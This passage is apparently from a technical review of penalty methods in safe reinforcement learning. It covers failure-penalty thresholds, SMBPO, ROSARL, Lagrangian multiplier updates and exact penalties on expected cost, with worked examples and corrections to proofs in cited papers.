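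Detecting doomed states early helps more than raising the penalty. With γ = 0.9 and N = 20, a designer who can recognise a doomed state on entry and penalise it there needs a penalty of about 10 instead of 82, and only 2.1 if the run also ends at that point. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) generalises this to any warning signal whose expected total is positive exactly when the policy is unsafe. Penalising a signal that also fires on safe runs may change which policy is optimal.

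Designers seldom know the two quantities needed to compute p*, the longest time to failure and the worst value in the kernel. If they knew the kernel exactly, they could forbid the actions that leave it instead of penalizing them. The formula is more useful for showing which design changes raise or lower the threshold. Some methods have the agent estimate a sufficient penalty as it learns.

### Random transitions

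If transitions are random, an unsafe policy may rarely fail. Suppose the shortcut leads to the hazard with probability q and otherwise straight to the end. The shortcut is then worth 1 − qp, and the penalty threshold becomes 1/q, which is 100 for a 1% risk and 10,000 for a risk of one in 10,000.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) studies an AI agent and an overseer, with small costs for asking and for intervening. It proves that a finite penalty suffices if every unsafe pair of policies violates the constraint by at least some fixed margin η. The penalty must then exceed c/((1 − γ)η), where c is the largest cost per step. If policies may randomise freely, there is no such margin, since an agent could take an unsafe shortcut with arbitrarily small probability. A finite penalty still suffices in a finite MDP, because the penalised problem has its maximum at deterministic policies. There are finitely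 many of these, so the smallest positive risk among them can serve as η.

A penalty can therefore be exact in a finite problem with random transitions, as long as some policy is perfectly safe. If every policy carries some risk, a huge penalty makes the agent minimise risk however much reward it loses. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to harm the solution in that case and recommend a limit on risk instead.

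### When the time to failure has no bound

A finite deterministic problem always satisfies the assumption about the time to failure. From a doomed state, the system cannot visit the same state twice before failing, because the agent could then repeat the loop forever and never fail. N is therefore at most the number of doomed states. On the satellite's grid of 401 by 301 states, this bound is much too loose to be useful in the formula.

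Continuous systems are harder. Control theory usually assumes Lipschitz dynamics, meaning the difference between the velocities at two states is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between them. Take a system whose position x changes at the rate x + u, where the agent chooses u between −1 and 1, and which fails when x reaches 2 or −2. The kernel is the interval from −1 to 1. If the system starts just outside it, at 1 + ε, and the agent pushes back as hard as it can, its distance from the kernel grows as εeᵗ and it fails after ln(1/ε) units of time. That is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001. The time to failure has no upper bound as ε shrinks, so p* is infinite.

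The zeroth-order condition fails here too. Just outside the kernel, the penalty is so far in the future that it has almost no weight, so values change continuously across the boundary and no finite penalty creates a gap. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that in continuous time both of their assumptions rule out Lipschitz dynamics. A finite penalty may still work in such systems, but proving this would require conditions on the slopes of the value function, which they leave as an open problem.

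Their defence is that the smooth models are wrong at the boundary. A standard pendulum model of walking has states from which a robot would take infinitely many steps to fall. Yet numerical studies of this and similar models found that a walker that can avoid falling at all can stop within two steps. Similarly, biologists modelled honeybee landings with an equation under which touchdown takes infinitely long, but real bees stretch out their legs and land. The point is fair for robots and bees, but it also means that the designer has to measure the time to failure, because it can't be calculated from the model used for control.

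### Agents that keep exploring

Several popular algorithms do not maximise the penalised return itself. Soft actor-critic, for example, adds a bonus for randomness (entropy) in the agent's choices, weighted by a "temperature" α. Its optimal policy gives every action a positive probability, so Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues conclude that no finite penalty is exact for it. In the shortcut example the agent takes the shortcut with probability

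1 / (1 + e^((p − 1)/α)).

With α = 1, this is 27% for p = 2, 1.8% for p = 5 and 0.012% for p = 10.

They prove two weaker guarantees. A large enough penalty pushes the probability of every action that leaves the kernel below any chosen level. If the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the policy that always takes the most probable action is perfectly safe. Engineers often deploy this policy after training, so weakening the guarantee matters less than it first appears. Raising the temperature raises the penalty required, so the designer has to set the two together.

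Unlike the penalty alone, the entropy bonus also encourages the agent to keep its distance from the edge of the kernel, because the bonus rewards varied actions and fewer actions are safe near the edge. In a simulated pendulum task with a penalty of 90 for tipping past 90 degrees, agents trained at higher temperatures stayed more upright and withstood stronger random disturbances. They also leaned less far towards the target angle, which lowered their reward. In a hopping task, some agents trained at a high temperature stood still.

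### What large penalties cost in practice

According to the theorem, a larger penalty never harms the optimal policy, but it can make that policy harder to find. Suppose an agent in the shortcut example is exploring and takes the shortcut 1% of the time. Its return has a standard deviation of about 0.1 if p = 2 and about 99 if p = 1,000, while the reward at stake is only 1. *CSPO* (2026) lists this amplified noise in the learning signal, along with excessive caution, as a drawback of penalty methods in deep reinforcement learning. Massiani and colleagues also warn of poor exploration and numerical trouble, and advise using the smallest sufficient penalty. However, if the penalty is barely above the threshold, a small error in the value estimates is enough to reverse the choice. With p = 1.01, for example, the slow option is better than the shortcut by only 0.01.

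In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained soft actor-critic with a low penalty and with a high one on two simulated vehicles, and compared both with their own method, PS2-RL. PS2-RL adjusts each action so that a backup policy can still bring the vehicle to safety. One vehicle had to stay in a lane, and the other, a quadrotor, had to fly a loop under a ceiling. In both tasks the target path left the safe region by design, so a vehicle could not follow it exactly and stay safe. They trained each method ten times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes.

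| Task | Method | Safe episodes | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Lane keeping | High penalty | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Lane keeping | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.53 m |
| Quadrotor loop | Low penalty | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Quadrotor loop | High penalty | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Quadrotor loop | PS2-RL | 100% | 0.59 m |

The high penalty limited the quadrotor's worst violation to 4 millimetres, but the lane error was twice the lowest error a safe vehicle could achieve. Since the penalty does not change the best safe policy, the excess error must come from learning or from the entropy bonus, which also pushes the vehicle away from the boundary. The experiment does not separate these two causes.

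The theorem does not cover neural networks, because it relies on the values inside the kernel being independent of those outside. A network that lowers its estimate for a state from which failure is unavoidable may also lower it for a safe neighbour. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty suffices for neural networks. The penalty also does not protect the agent during training, since an agent without a model learns about the penalty by failing.

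### Penalties that grow with distance

A designer can also penalise the agent for how far it strays outside an allowed region and for how long. Kim, Jang and Kim (2026), in *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, analyse a penalty of distance/ε per unit of time outside the region, with the distance capped, so a smaller ε gives a harsher penalty. The system can return to the region after leaving it. As ε approaches 0, the optimal cost converges to that of the constrained problem, but for any positive ε the penalty still permits excursions.

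The penalty does limit violations. If each unit of discounted time at a distance of δ or more from the safe region costs at least δ/ε, and all other costs are non-negative, then a policy with a total discounted cost of at most C spends at most Cε/δ of discounted time that far from the region. With C = 2, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.2 units of discounted time, and an agent could use all of it for one serious violation.

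One of their test problems shows how an optimal agent can remain outside the allowed region permanently. The agent moves along a line at a velocity a between −1 and 1 and incurs a cost of 1 − a per unit of time, so it always benefits from moving right, but it must not pass a certain point. Costs at time t are weighted by e⁻ᵗ. Integration by parts shows that being a distance y beyond the point lowers the agent's cost by y per unit of time. If the penalty is the squared distance divided by ε, as in their experiments, the net cost y²/ε − y is lowest at y = ε/2. With ε = 0.01, the agent settles 0.005 outside the region. A smaller ε makes the penalty harsher and moves the agent closer to the boundary, but never back inside.

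This happens because a squared distance has zero slope at the boundary, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. *CSPO* makes the same point about budgets on expected cost: smooth penalties typically need infinite strength to be exact, and only certain penalties with a kink at the boundary can be exact at finite strength. The unsquared distance has such a kink. In the test problem, its net cost is y/ε − y, which is lowest at y = 0 for any ε below 1, so the penalty is exact.

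A kink in the penalty does not always make it exact. Dolgopolik finds that a penalty on the largest violation along a path is exact for linear systems with convex constraints, provided that some path satisfies the constraints with a margin. His result for penalties that add up the violation over time requires further conditions, and such penalties can fail to be exact. An excursion of depth d that lasts for a time proportional to d adds up to a violation of only about d². If the agent gains an amount proportional to d, the gain from a shallow enough excursion exceeds the penalty at any finite strength.

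A fixed failure penalty avoids this because the loss jumps at the kernel's boundary. A system that leaves the kernel, however slightly, loses at least pγᴺ, measured from the moment it enters a doomed state. The jump exists only if the time to failure is bounded, which the usual smooth models do not guarantee. Kim and colleagues use those models, assuming that the dynamics are Lipschitz and that at every point of the boundary some action moves the system inward at no less than some fixed speed.

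Small excursions outside the allowed region may be tolerable if the designer draws it with a margin. Kim and colleagues trained six controllers to steer around five round obstacles, with ε = 0.01 and no other safeguard. None hit an obstacle in 200 test runs each, but two never reached the goal and a third reached it only 67 times.

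## Estimating the penalty from a learned model or from experience

When the designer cannot compute the smallest sufficient failure penalty, an agent can sometimes estimate a cruder one as it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) presents Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), which computes a penalty from the range of the rewards and trains the agent partly on a learned model of the system. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) computes the penalty from the range of the agent's value estimates and needs no model.

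### The braking car

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car approaching a pedestrian. Suppose the car is moving at its top speed of 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car will hit them after 2 seconds even under full braking. Thomas and colleagues call such a state irrecoverable, meaning that a violation has not yet occurred but can no longer be avoided.

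The designer has to list the violations but not the irrecoverable states, because identifying those would require knowing how the system moves. Thomas and colleagues instead assume that a violation follows within H steps of entering any irrecoverable state. The car takes at most 4 seconds to stop, and if it cannot avoid the pedestrian, it hits them within that time, so H can be 40 steps of a tenth of a second.

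### A penalty from the range of rewards

In SMBPO's shaped problem, an agent that commits a violation stays where it is for ever and receives −C at every step. The derivation of C compares the worst safe outcome with the best unsafe one. An agent that stays safe for ever earns at least r_min per step, for a total of r_min/(1 − γ). An agent that takes an unsafe action earns at most r_max per step for H steps and −C per step from then on, which adds up to

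[ r_max (1 − γᴴ) − C γᴴ ] / (1 − γ).

This is below the safe total if

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 when the discount factor is 0.99 and H = 10, and about 193 when the discount factor is 0.9 and H = 50. The first figure is small because the penalty applies at every step forever, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 10.6.

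The printed proof is off by one step. H is measured from the irrecoverable state, but the comparison starts one step earlier, at the last safe state, and the agent earns a reward on that step too. The exponent should therefore be H + 1, which raises the two thresholds to 0.117 and 215. A penalty of 215 per step is equivalent to a single penalty of 2,146, almost the same as the 2,147 from Massiani and colleagues' formula for the same discount and delay.

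A variant of the shortcut example shows that a penalty can satisfy the printed formula and still be too small. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose hazard is irrecoverable rather than a violation. The agent earns 1 for taking the shortcut and another 1 in hazard, then crashes, so H = 1. The printed formula requires C > 0.11. With C = 0.2, however, the shortcut is worth 1 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.81/0.1 = 0.28, so the agent prefers it to slow, which is worth 0. The corrected threshold is 0.235.

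In practice the designer has to guess H, and Thomas and colleagues advise choosing a value above the true one. One extra step is enough to correct the formula. A much larger H makes the simulations less accurate, because SMBPO also simulates H steps into the future and the model's errors accumulate over those steps. The algorithm takes r_min and r_max from the rewards collected so far, so C can be too low early in training.

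### The Bellmin operator

A learned model is never perfectly accurate. In the theory behind SMBPO, the model therefore returns a set T̂(s, a) of possible next states for each state and action. It is calibrated if the set always contains the true next state. Thomas and colleagues then define a pessimistic operator, which they call Bellmin:

(BQ)(s, a) = r̃(s, a) + γ min_{s′ ∈ T̂(s, a)} maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

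Here Q(s, a) estimates the long-run value of taking action a in state s, and r̃ is the reward including the penalty. The operator computes this value as if the worst state in the set comes next and the agent acts optimally from there.

The proof that Bellmin is a contraction is the same as for the ordinary operator, except that a minimum over next states replaces the average. Suppose two guesses differ by at most Δ in the value of every next state. At the state where the second guess has its minimum, the first guess is at most Δ higher, so the first minimum is at most Δ above the second. The same holds with the guesses swapped, so the two minimums differ by at most Δ. Discounting reduces this difference to at most γΔ, so Bellmin is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point.

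If the model is calibrated, this fixed point is a lower bound on the true values of the shaped problem. The set then contains the true next state, so the minimum over the set cannot exceed that state's value, and a Bellmin update never gives more than an ordinary Bellman update of the same guess. Because both operators are also monotone, Bellmin estimates that start from the same guess as the ordinary ones stay at or below them after every update and in the limit.

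The lower bound lets the agent certify actions as safe. When C is large enough, every unsafe action has a true value below r_min/(1 − γ), so its pessimistic value is also below this cutoff. If any action in a state has a pessimistic value at or above the cutoff, the action with the highest pessimistic value must be safe. With rewards between 0 and 1, the cutoff is zero.

In the shortcut example, let hazard be a violation, with γ = 0.9 and C = 0.2. Hazard is worth −2 and the shortcut 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. If the model predicts the end of the episode as the only possible outcome of slow, slow has a pessimistic value of 0 and the agent chooses it. If the model's set of possible outcomes for slow also includes hazard, slow's pessimistic value drops to −1.8 and the agent takes the shortcut. This is consistent with the theorem, since neither action reaches the cutoff. A designer can make any model calibrated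 by enlarging its sets, but if the sets are too large, no action can be certified. Thomas and colleagues think it plausible that some action reaches the cutoff in states the agent has already visited, but they do not prove it.

### SMBPO in practice

The software trains several neural networks to predict the next state. It starts from states the agent has visited and simulates H steps, using a randomly chosen network at each step. It then fits the value estimates to the average over the networks instead of the minimum, which the Bellmin operator uses. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because the minimum was too cautious and hampered exploration.

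Averaging over the models instead of taking the minimum still gives a contraction, because the result is the ordinary Bellman operator for a system that picks one of the models at random. But its fixed point is no longer a lower bound. If one of five models correctly predicts a crash with a value of −2 and the other four predict a value of 0, the minimum is −2 but the average is −0.4. SMBPO also builds on soft actor-critic, whose entropy bonus keeps some probability on every action.

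Thomas and colleagues tested SMBPO on four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. The robots earned reward for moving forward, with a small deduction for effort. An episode ended with a violation if the robot fell over or, for the cheetah, if its head touched the ground. The standard versions of three of these tasks give a bonus for every step the robot stays up. Thomas and colleagues removed it because it already rewards safety. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10, which worked slightly better than H = 5, and ran each algorithm five times.

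In plots of return against total violations, SMBPO matched or exceeded the return of four model-free safety methods "with a fraction of the violations". Some of this advantage may come from the model, which lets an agent learn from fewer real steps and so from fewer falls. The other methods' settings may also have contributed, because their safety estimates used discount factors of 0.5 or 0.6, which gave a fall ten steps away a weight of at most 0.6%. The comparison with MBPO, the same model-based algorithm without the penalty, is more informative. MBPO learned about as efficiently as SMBPO but had more violations. Raising C in SMBPO reduced violations further but slowed the growth of reward.

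SMBPO does not prevent violations during training, and it collects its first data with a random policy. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) also uses learned models pessimistically, but its method falls back on a conservative policy that the designer supplies, and the paper proves that the method is safe throughout learning.

### Random transitions need a gap in risk

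SMBPO's theory covers deterministic systems. For stochastic systems, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension in which an action is irrecoverable if it leads to a violation with probability at least p no matter how the agent acts afterwards. They assume that every such action leads to a violation within H steps with probability at least q, and say that q cannot exceed p.

If that were so, no penalty would satisfy their conditions when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An action that counts as safe may still fail with a probability just under p, so the penalty can lower its value by almost pC/(1 − γ). The derivation guarantees only that the penalty lowers an irrecoverable action's value by at least qγᴴC/(1 − γ), which is a smaller amount. Raising C therefore makes the comparison worse for the safe action.

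The extension can work if there is a gap between the two groups, so that q can be larger than p. Suppose every action either allows the risk to stay below 1% or leads to a violation within 10 steps at least half the time. With γ = 0.99, the formula then gives a threshold of about 1.24 per step.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues treat random transitions directly. They call a policy safe if it has the lowest possible probability of ending in an unsafe state, wherever it starts. That probability may be well above zero. There is no discounting, every unsafe state ends the run, and the agent receives a fixed reward R̄ for entering one in place of the usual reward. They set this to what they call the Minmax penalty:

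R̄ = min{ R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/K }.

The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, over all starting states and all deterministic policies that eventually finish. Roughly, it limits how much more reward one policy can earn than another. The controllability K (C in their notation) measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For each pair of different policies, there is a starting state from which their probabilities of ending safely differ most. K is the smallest of these maximum differences over all pairs.

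They prove that every optimal policy is safe if the reward for entering unsafe states is below R̄, and that optimal policies are unsafe if it is above R̄, whatever the task rewards are.

They illustrate the formula with a "chain walk". At the start the agent has two actions. One leads to a middle state with probability 1 − u and to an unsafe state with probability u, and the other reverses these probabilities. From the middle state the agent reaches the goal with probability 1 − u at each step and otherwise stays put. Every step costs 1, except that entering the unsafe state costs a penalty λ instead.

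When u is below 0.5, the first action is safer. Reaching the goal through the middle state has an average cost of L = 1 + 1/(1 − u), so the first action is worth −(1 − u)L − uλ and the second is worth −uL − (1 − u)λ. The first is better exactly when λ > L. The printed formula, with D = 2 and K = 1 − 2u, instead gives a threshold of 2/(1 − 2u) for λ.

| u | Lowest possible failure probability | Smallest sufficient penalty | Minmax formula |
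|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 2.11 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 2.33 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 2.67 | 10 |

At u = 0.25, a penalty of 3 makes the safer action optimal, although the second half of the theorem implies that this penalty is too small. The second half also fails for any task whose reward already favours safety. If slow earned 1 in the shortcut example and the shortcut earned nothing, the agent would choose slow without any penalty. The proof contains a sign error. A safe policy's failure probability minus another policy's is zero or negative, but the proof replaces this difference with the positive number K.

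A separate problem is that K is zero when two different policies are equally safe, so the formula divides by zero. This happens even in the chain walk, where the choice of action in the middle state has no effect. Nangue Tasse and colleagues set such duplicates aside as irrelevant in that example, but their general definition of K includes them. K is also zero in a maze with two equally safe routes to the goal.

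### An argument that does hold

In a finite MDP it is again enough to compare the deterministic policies. For each such policy π, let G(π) be its expected reward before the penalty and f(π) its probability of failure from the starting state. Let W be the difference between the highest and lowest G, let f* be the lowest failure probability, and let δ be the smallest positive value of f(π) − f*. Then any penalty

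λ > W/δ

is sufficient. A policy that is not among the safest earns at most W more than a safest one, but it fails more often by at least δ, so the penalty costs it at least λδ > W more. The safest policies all lose the same λf*, so the agent picks the one with the highest reward among them. If no positive δ exists, all policies are equally safe and any penalty will do. To cover every starting state, the designer takes the largest of the thresholds.

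In the chain walk with u = 0.25, the two actions earn −1.75 and −0.58 before the penalty, and their risks differ by 0.5. W/δ is therefore 2.33, which is the exact threshold. With more policies, W/δ can be larger than necessary, because the policy that earns the most may not be the one whose risk is closest to f*. The first half of Nangue Tasse and colleagues' theorem follows from the same argument if the designer replaces K with the smallest positive gap in risk and counts 0 among the possible rewards. Every G then lies between R_min D and R_max D, so W is at most (R_max − R_min)D.

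The required penalty depends on δ, which is hard to determine. If the shortcut leads to a hazard only 1% of the time, it earns 0.99 before the penalty and δ is 0.01, so the penalty has to exceed 99. Finding δ requires knowing the risk of every policy, including those the agent should never try.

### Estimating the penalty during learning

The practical version of ROSARL avoids D and K. The agent records the lowest and highest values among the rewards it has received and its own value estimates, both starting at 0. Whenever it enters an unsafe state, it receives as its reward

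min{ R_min, V_min − V_max }.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues justify this by noting that D times the range of rewards roughly equals the range of values, and that K = 1 in a deterministic environment where a safe goal is reachable. They expect each failure in a random environment to lower the value estimates and so raise the penalty.

In the basic shortcut example, the rule works from the agent's first visit to hazard. The agent observes a reward of 1, sets V_max to 1 and receives −1 instead. Slow is worth 0, so the agent soon prefers it.

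If only 1% of shortcuts lead to hazard, the rule fails. The penalty would have to exceed 99 to deter the agent. But V_max stays at 1, and V_min stays at 0 because the agent can always choose slow, so the penalty remains 1. The shortcut is then worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the agent keeps taking it. Further failures do not raise the penalty, since the best available value at the start never becomes negative.

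### Gridworld and Safety Gym results

The first test was a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without stepping into lava. The agent earned 1 at the goal and lost 0.1 per step. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained it with Q-learning, replaced its action with a random one with probability 0, 0.25 or 0.5, and averaged the results over 70 runs. The learned penalty grew with this slip probability, within a plotted range of about 1.25 to 2.75. With no slips, the agent consistently avoided the lava. More frequent slips led to more failures, which was unavoidable because the agent started next to the lava. With a slip probability of 0.25, they also tried fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty was a good compromise between safety and learning speed.

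The harder test used Safety Gym, where a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision ended the episode. They added their penalty to TRPO, a standard learning algorithm, and compared it with plain TRPO and with two methods that try to keep the expected constraint cost within a budget, running each method 10 times. The other methods earned more reward but failed fairly often, because they took risky direct routes. With the learned penalty, the robot took longer routes and failed far less often.

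The ROSARL experiments set the budget of the two constrained methods to 0, which makes the comparison reasonably fair. They also included the usual Safety Gym budget of 25, but this has no effect because an episode that ends at the first collision can never have a cost above 1. In the original version of the task, where the robot can drive on after a collision, ROSARL still had the fewest violations but struggled to earn reward. Its theory does not apply there because unsafe states no longer end the episode.

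### Later versions

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024), a later workshop version, weakens the theorem by dropping the claim that the formula gives the exact threshold. It defines the Minmax penalty as the smallest one that makes optimal policies safe for all task rewards, and uses the diameter and controllability only to bound it from above and below. It also shows that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for every case unless P = NP. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the practical rule, which uses the difference between the lowest and highest value estimates as the penalty.

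A planner that knows the transition probabilities can find the safest policies without any penalty. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes a criterion called S3P, which Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed in 2012. The planner first finds the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then picks the one with the lowest expected cost over the runs that succeed. With S3P, as with a large enough penalty, the planner accepts any loss of efficiency for the slightest reduction in risk. A smaller penalty allows a compromise, but Roche, Watanabe and Chanel point out that the operator can then control the accepted risk only indirectly, by tuning the penalty.

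## Penalties when some risk is allowed

In the shortcut example, no fixed penalty makes the agent use exactly the risk allowed. Suppose the penalty subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of constraint cost. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability p then has an expected total of p − λp = (1 − λ)p. If λ is below 1, the agent always takes the shortcut, and its expected cost is five times the budget of 0.2. If λ is above 1, it never takes the shortcut and gives up the expected reward of 0.2 that the budget permits. If λ is 1, every policy has an expected total of 0, so the best feasible policy, p = 0.2, ties with policies that are too cautious and with policies that exceed the budget.

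The budget does not appear in this calculation, so the tie would still be at λ = 1 with a budget of 0.7. The designer therefore cannot use λ to specify the budget. In larger problems, as λ rises, the optimal policy jumps from one deterministic policy to another, and the expected cost skips the values in between. If the jumps are small, a well-chosen λ can bring the expected cost close to the budget.

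Massiani and colleagues give a similar counterexample with discounting. From a safe state, the agent can stay for no reward, or leave for a reward of 1 and fail one step later. With γ = 0.1, leaving has a discounted risk of 0.1. The limit on risk is 0.01, so the agent may leave with probability at most 0.1. The two actions have equal value when the penalty for failure is 10, and every probability of leaving is then optimal. This assumes the agent chooses only once. If it chooses again at every step it stays, the best allowed probability of leaving is 1/11 per step, but the actions still have equal value at a penalty of 10. A large enough penalty does work when the agent must never fail, because a deterministic policy is then optimal.

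### Strong duality and its limits

Optimisation theory seems to offer a way out. Let R(π) be a policy's expected reward and C(π) its expected constraint cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ (C(π) − d0).

For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian L of a feasible policy is at least its reward, because C(π) ≤ d0. The maximum of L over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward. Constrained MDPs have strong duality, which means that this bound equals the best feasible reward when λ is the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ*.

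In the shortcut example, the bound is max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.2λ. It equals 1 at λ = 0, 0.6 at λ = 0.5, 0.2 at λ = 1 and 0.4 at λ = 2. The lowest bound, 0.2, equals the return of the best feasible policy, so strong duality holds even though the fixed penalty fails.

The reason is that strong duality guarantees only that the best feasible policy is among the maximisers of L at λ*, and there may be others. To single it out, we must also require that the policy stays within budget and, if λ* is positive, uses the whole budget. Only p = 0.2 does both, but an agent that sees only the reward minus the penalty cannot check either condition. Massiani and colleagues note that primal-dual algorithms, which adjust the policy and λ together, typically assume that the solution they find is feasible.

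The multiplier is still worth estimating, and a safe baseline policy helps. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) contains a short proof. Let π_b be a baseline with slack δ, and π* the best feasible policy. Since π* maximises L at λ*, its reward is at least R(π_b) + λ*δ, and so

λ* ≤ (R(π*) − R(π_b)) / δ.

In the shortcut example, always choosing slow has a slack of 0.2 and earns 0.2 less than the best feasible policy. The bound is therefore 0.2/0.2 = 1, which is the exact multiplier. A designer who knows only that total rewards lie between 0 and 1 gets the looser bound 1/δ = 5.

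### A price that changes during training

Lagrange multiplier methods train the agent on the shaped reward r − λd and keep changing λ. After each round of training, the update is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d0)),

where η is a step size. The price goes up when the policy exceeds the budget and down when it leaves some of the budget unused.

An early version for neural networks was Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor introduced in 2018. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, describe it as a Lagrangian method with several timescales, meaning its parts learn at different speeds. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*, object that such methods penalise costs already incurred and ignore those still to come. The objection is only partly right. The agent maximises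 the total shaped reward, which includes penalties for future costs, but the weight on those penalties rises only after the agent has exceeded the cost limit.

In the shortcut example, let η = 0.1, start with λ = 0, and suppose that in each round the agent finds the optimal policy for the current λ, choosing slow in a tie. For 13 rounds it always takes the shortcut, and λ rises by 0.08 per round to 1.04. The agent then switches to slow, and λ falls by 0.02 per round until it drops below 1. After that, the agent repeats a cycle of one round of always taking the shortcut and four rounds of always going slow. Its average cost over the cycle is 0.2, which meets the budget, but it never follows the policy p = 0.2. If training stops after a round in which the agent takes the shortcut, the designer is left with a policy whose cost is five times the budget.

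The violations in the first 13 rounds are hard to avoid. A price that starts at 0 equals η times the total excess cost so far, as long as it has not fallen back to 0. The agent must therefore accumulate an excess of about 1/η before the price reaches 1. A step size of 0.01 makes later price swings ten times smaller, but the agent takes the shortcut for the first 125 rounds.

Changing the policy gradually does not stop the oscillation either. If p grows at a rate proportional to 1 − λ, and λ at a rate proportional to p − 0.2, the pair circles the solution forever. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns of such oscillation, and of violations when λ reacts too slowly. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the instability as a widely recognised problem even with a single multiplier. Using a network to set a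 separate multiplier for each state makes the instability worse, partly because raising the multiplier at a hazard can also raise it in safe states nearby.

Several remedies come from control engineering. Gao and colleagues explain that the ordinary update is integral control, which reacts to accumulated error. A PID controller also reacts to the current violation and to how fast it is changing. The current-violation term acts like friction on the pendulum. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of outside disturbances and shows that the ordinary and PID updates are, in form, special cases of its own update. PID control can still over-correct. In *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sun, Jiang and colleagues found that PID control alternated between satisfying and violating the constraint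 on their more complex tasks.

The augmented Lagrangian method combines the Lagrange multiplier λ with a quadratic penalty. In the shortcut example, with λ = 0 and a penalty of 5(p − 0.2)² above the budget, the best policy is p = 0.3. The method multiplies the violation of 0.1 by 10, twice the penalty's coefficient, and adds the result to λ, raising it to 1. Once λ is positive, the quadratic term also applies just below the budget, here from p = 0.1 upwards. The only optimal policy is then p = 0.2. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses this approach to make the final policy converge, not just the average over training.

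### Exact penalties on the expected cost

The designer can also charge the agent only for the part of its expected cost that exceeds the budget:

maximise R(π) − κ max(0, C(π) − d0).

If some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget and κ is greater than λ*, the policies that maximise this expression are exactly the best feasible policies. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) proves this theorem for convex problems in general.

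The theorem covers constrained MDPs because the attainable visit frequencies (how often a policy takes each action in each state) form a polytope, which is convex, and R and C are linear functions of them. Strong duality then supplies a multiplier λ* at which the best feasible policy π* maximises L, with L(π*, λ*) = R(π*). For any policy π that exceeds the budget,

R(π) − κ (C(π) − d0) < R(π) − λ* (C(π) − d0) ≤ R(π*).

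The strict inequality holds because the excess is positive and κ is greater than λ*. So no policy over the budget can be optimal. Policies within the budget incur no penalty, so the optimal policies are the best feasible ones.

In the shortcut example, where λ* = 1, the penalised value is p − κ max(0, p − 0.2):

| Weight κ | p = 0 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 | p = 1 | Optimal p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
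| 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | anything from 0.2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 |

With κ = 2, the only optimal policy takes the shortcut one time in five. The middle row shows why κ must be strictly greater than λ*. Sun and colleagues mistakenly allow κ = λ* as well, as do Milosevic and colleagues in their main text.

As with penalties on distance, the penalty must have a kink at the budget. Squaring the excess would remove the kink and move the optimum to 0.2 + 1/(2κ), which is over the budget. Adding a logarithmic barrier, μ log(0.2 − p), to the reward instead gives an optimum of 0.2 − μ for small μ, so the agent always leaves some of the budget unused.

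An exact penalty depends on the policy's overall expected cost, so the designer cannot write it as a fixed reward per step. A run through the hazard has a cost of 1 whether the agent takes the shortcut 20% or 100% of the time, but the penalty is 0 in the first case and 0.8κ in the second. With fixed rewards, some deterministic policy is always optimal, while here the only optimal policy randomises. Penalising each run for its own excess cost does not help, because every shortcut then receives a fixed penalty of 0.8κ, and the two routes tie at κ = 1.25.

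Algorithms therefore recompute the shaped reward as the policy changes. The agent learns from r while its policy is within budget and from r − κd while it is over budget. In the example with κ = 2, the agent raises p when p is below 0.2 and lowers it when p is above 0.2. With a fixed step size, p keeps moving around 0.2 but stays within about one step of it.

### Rewards weighted by predicted cost

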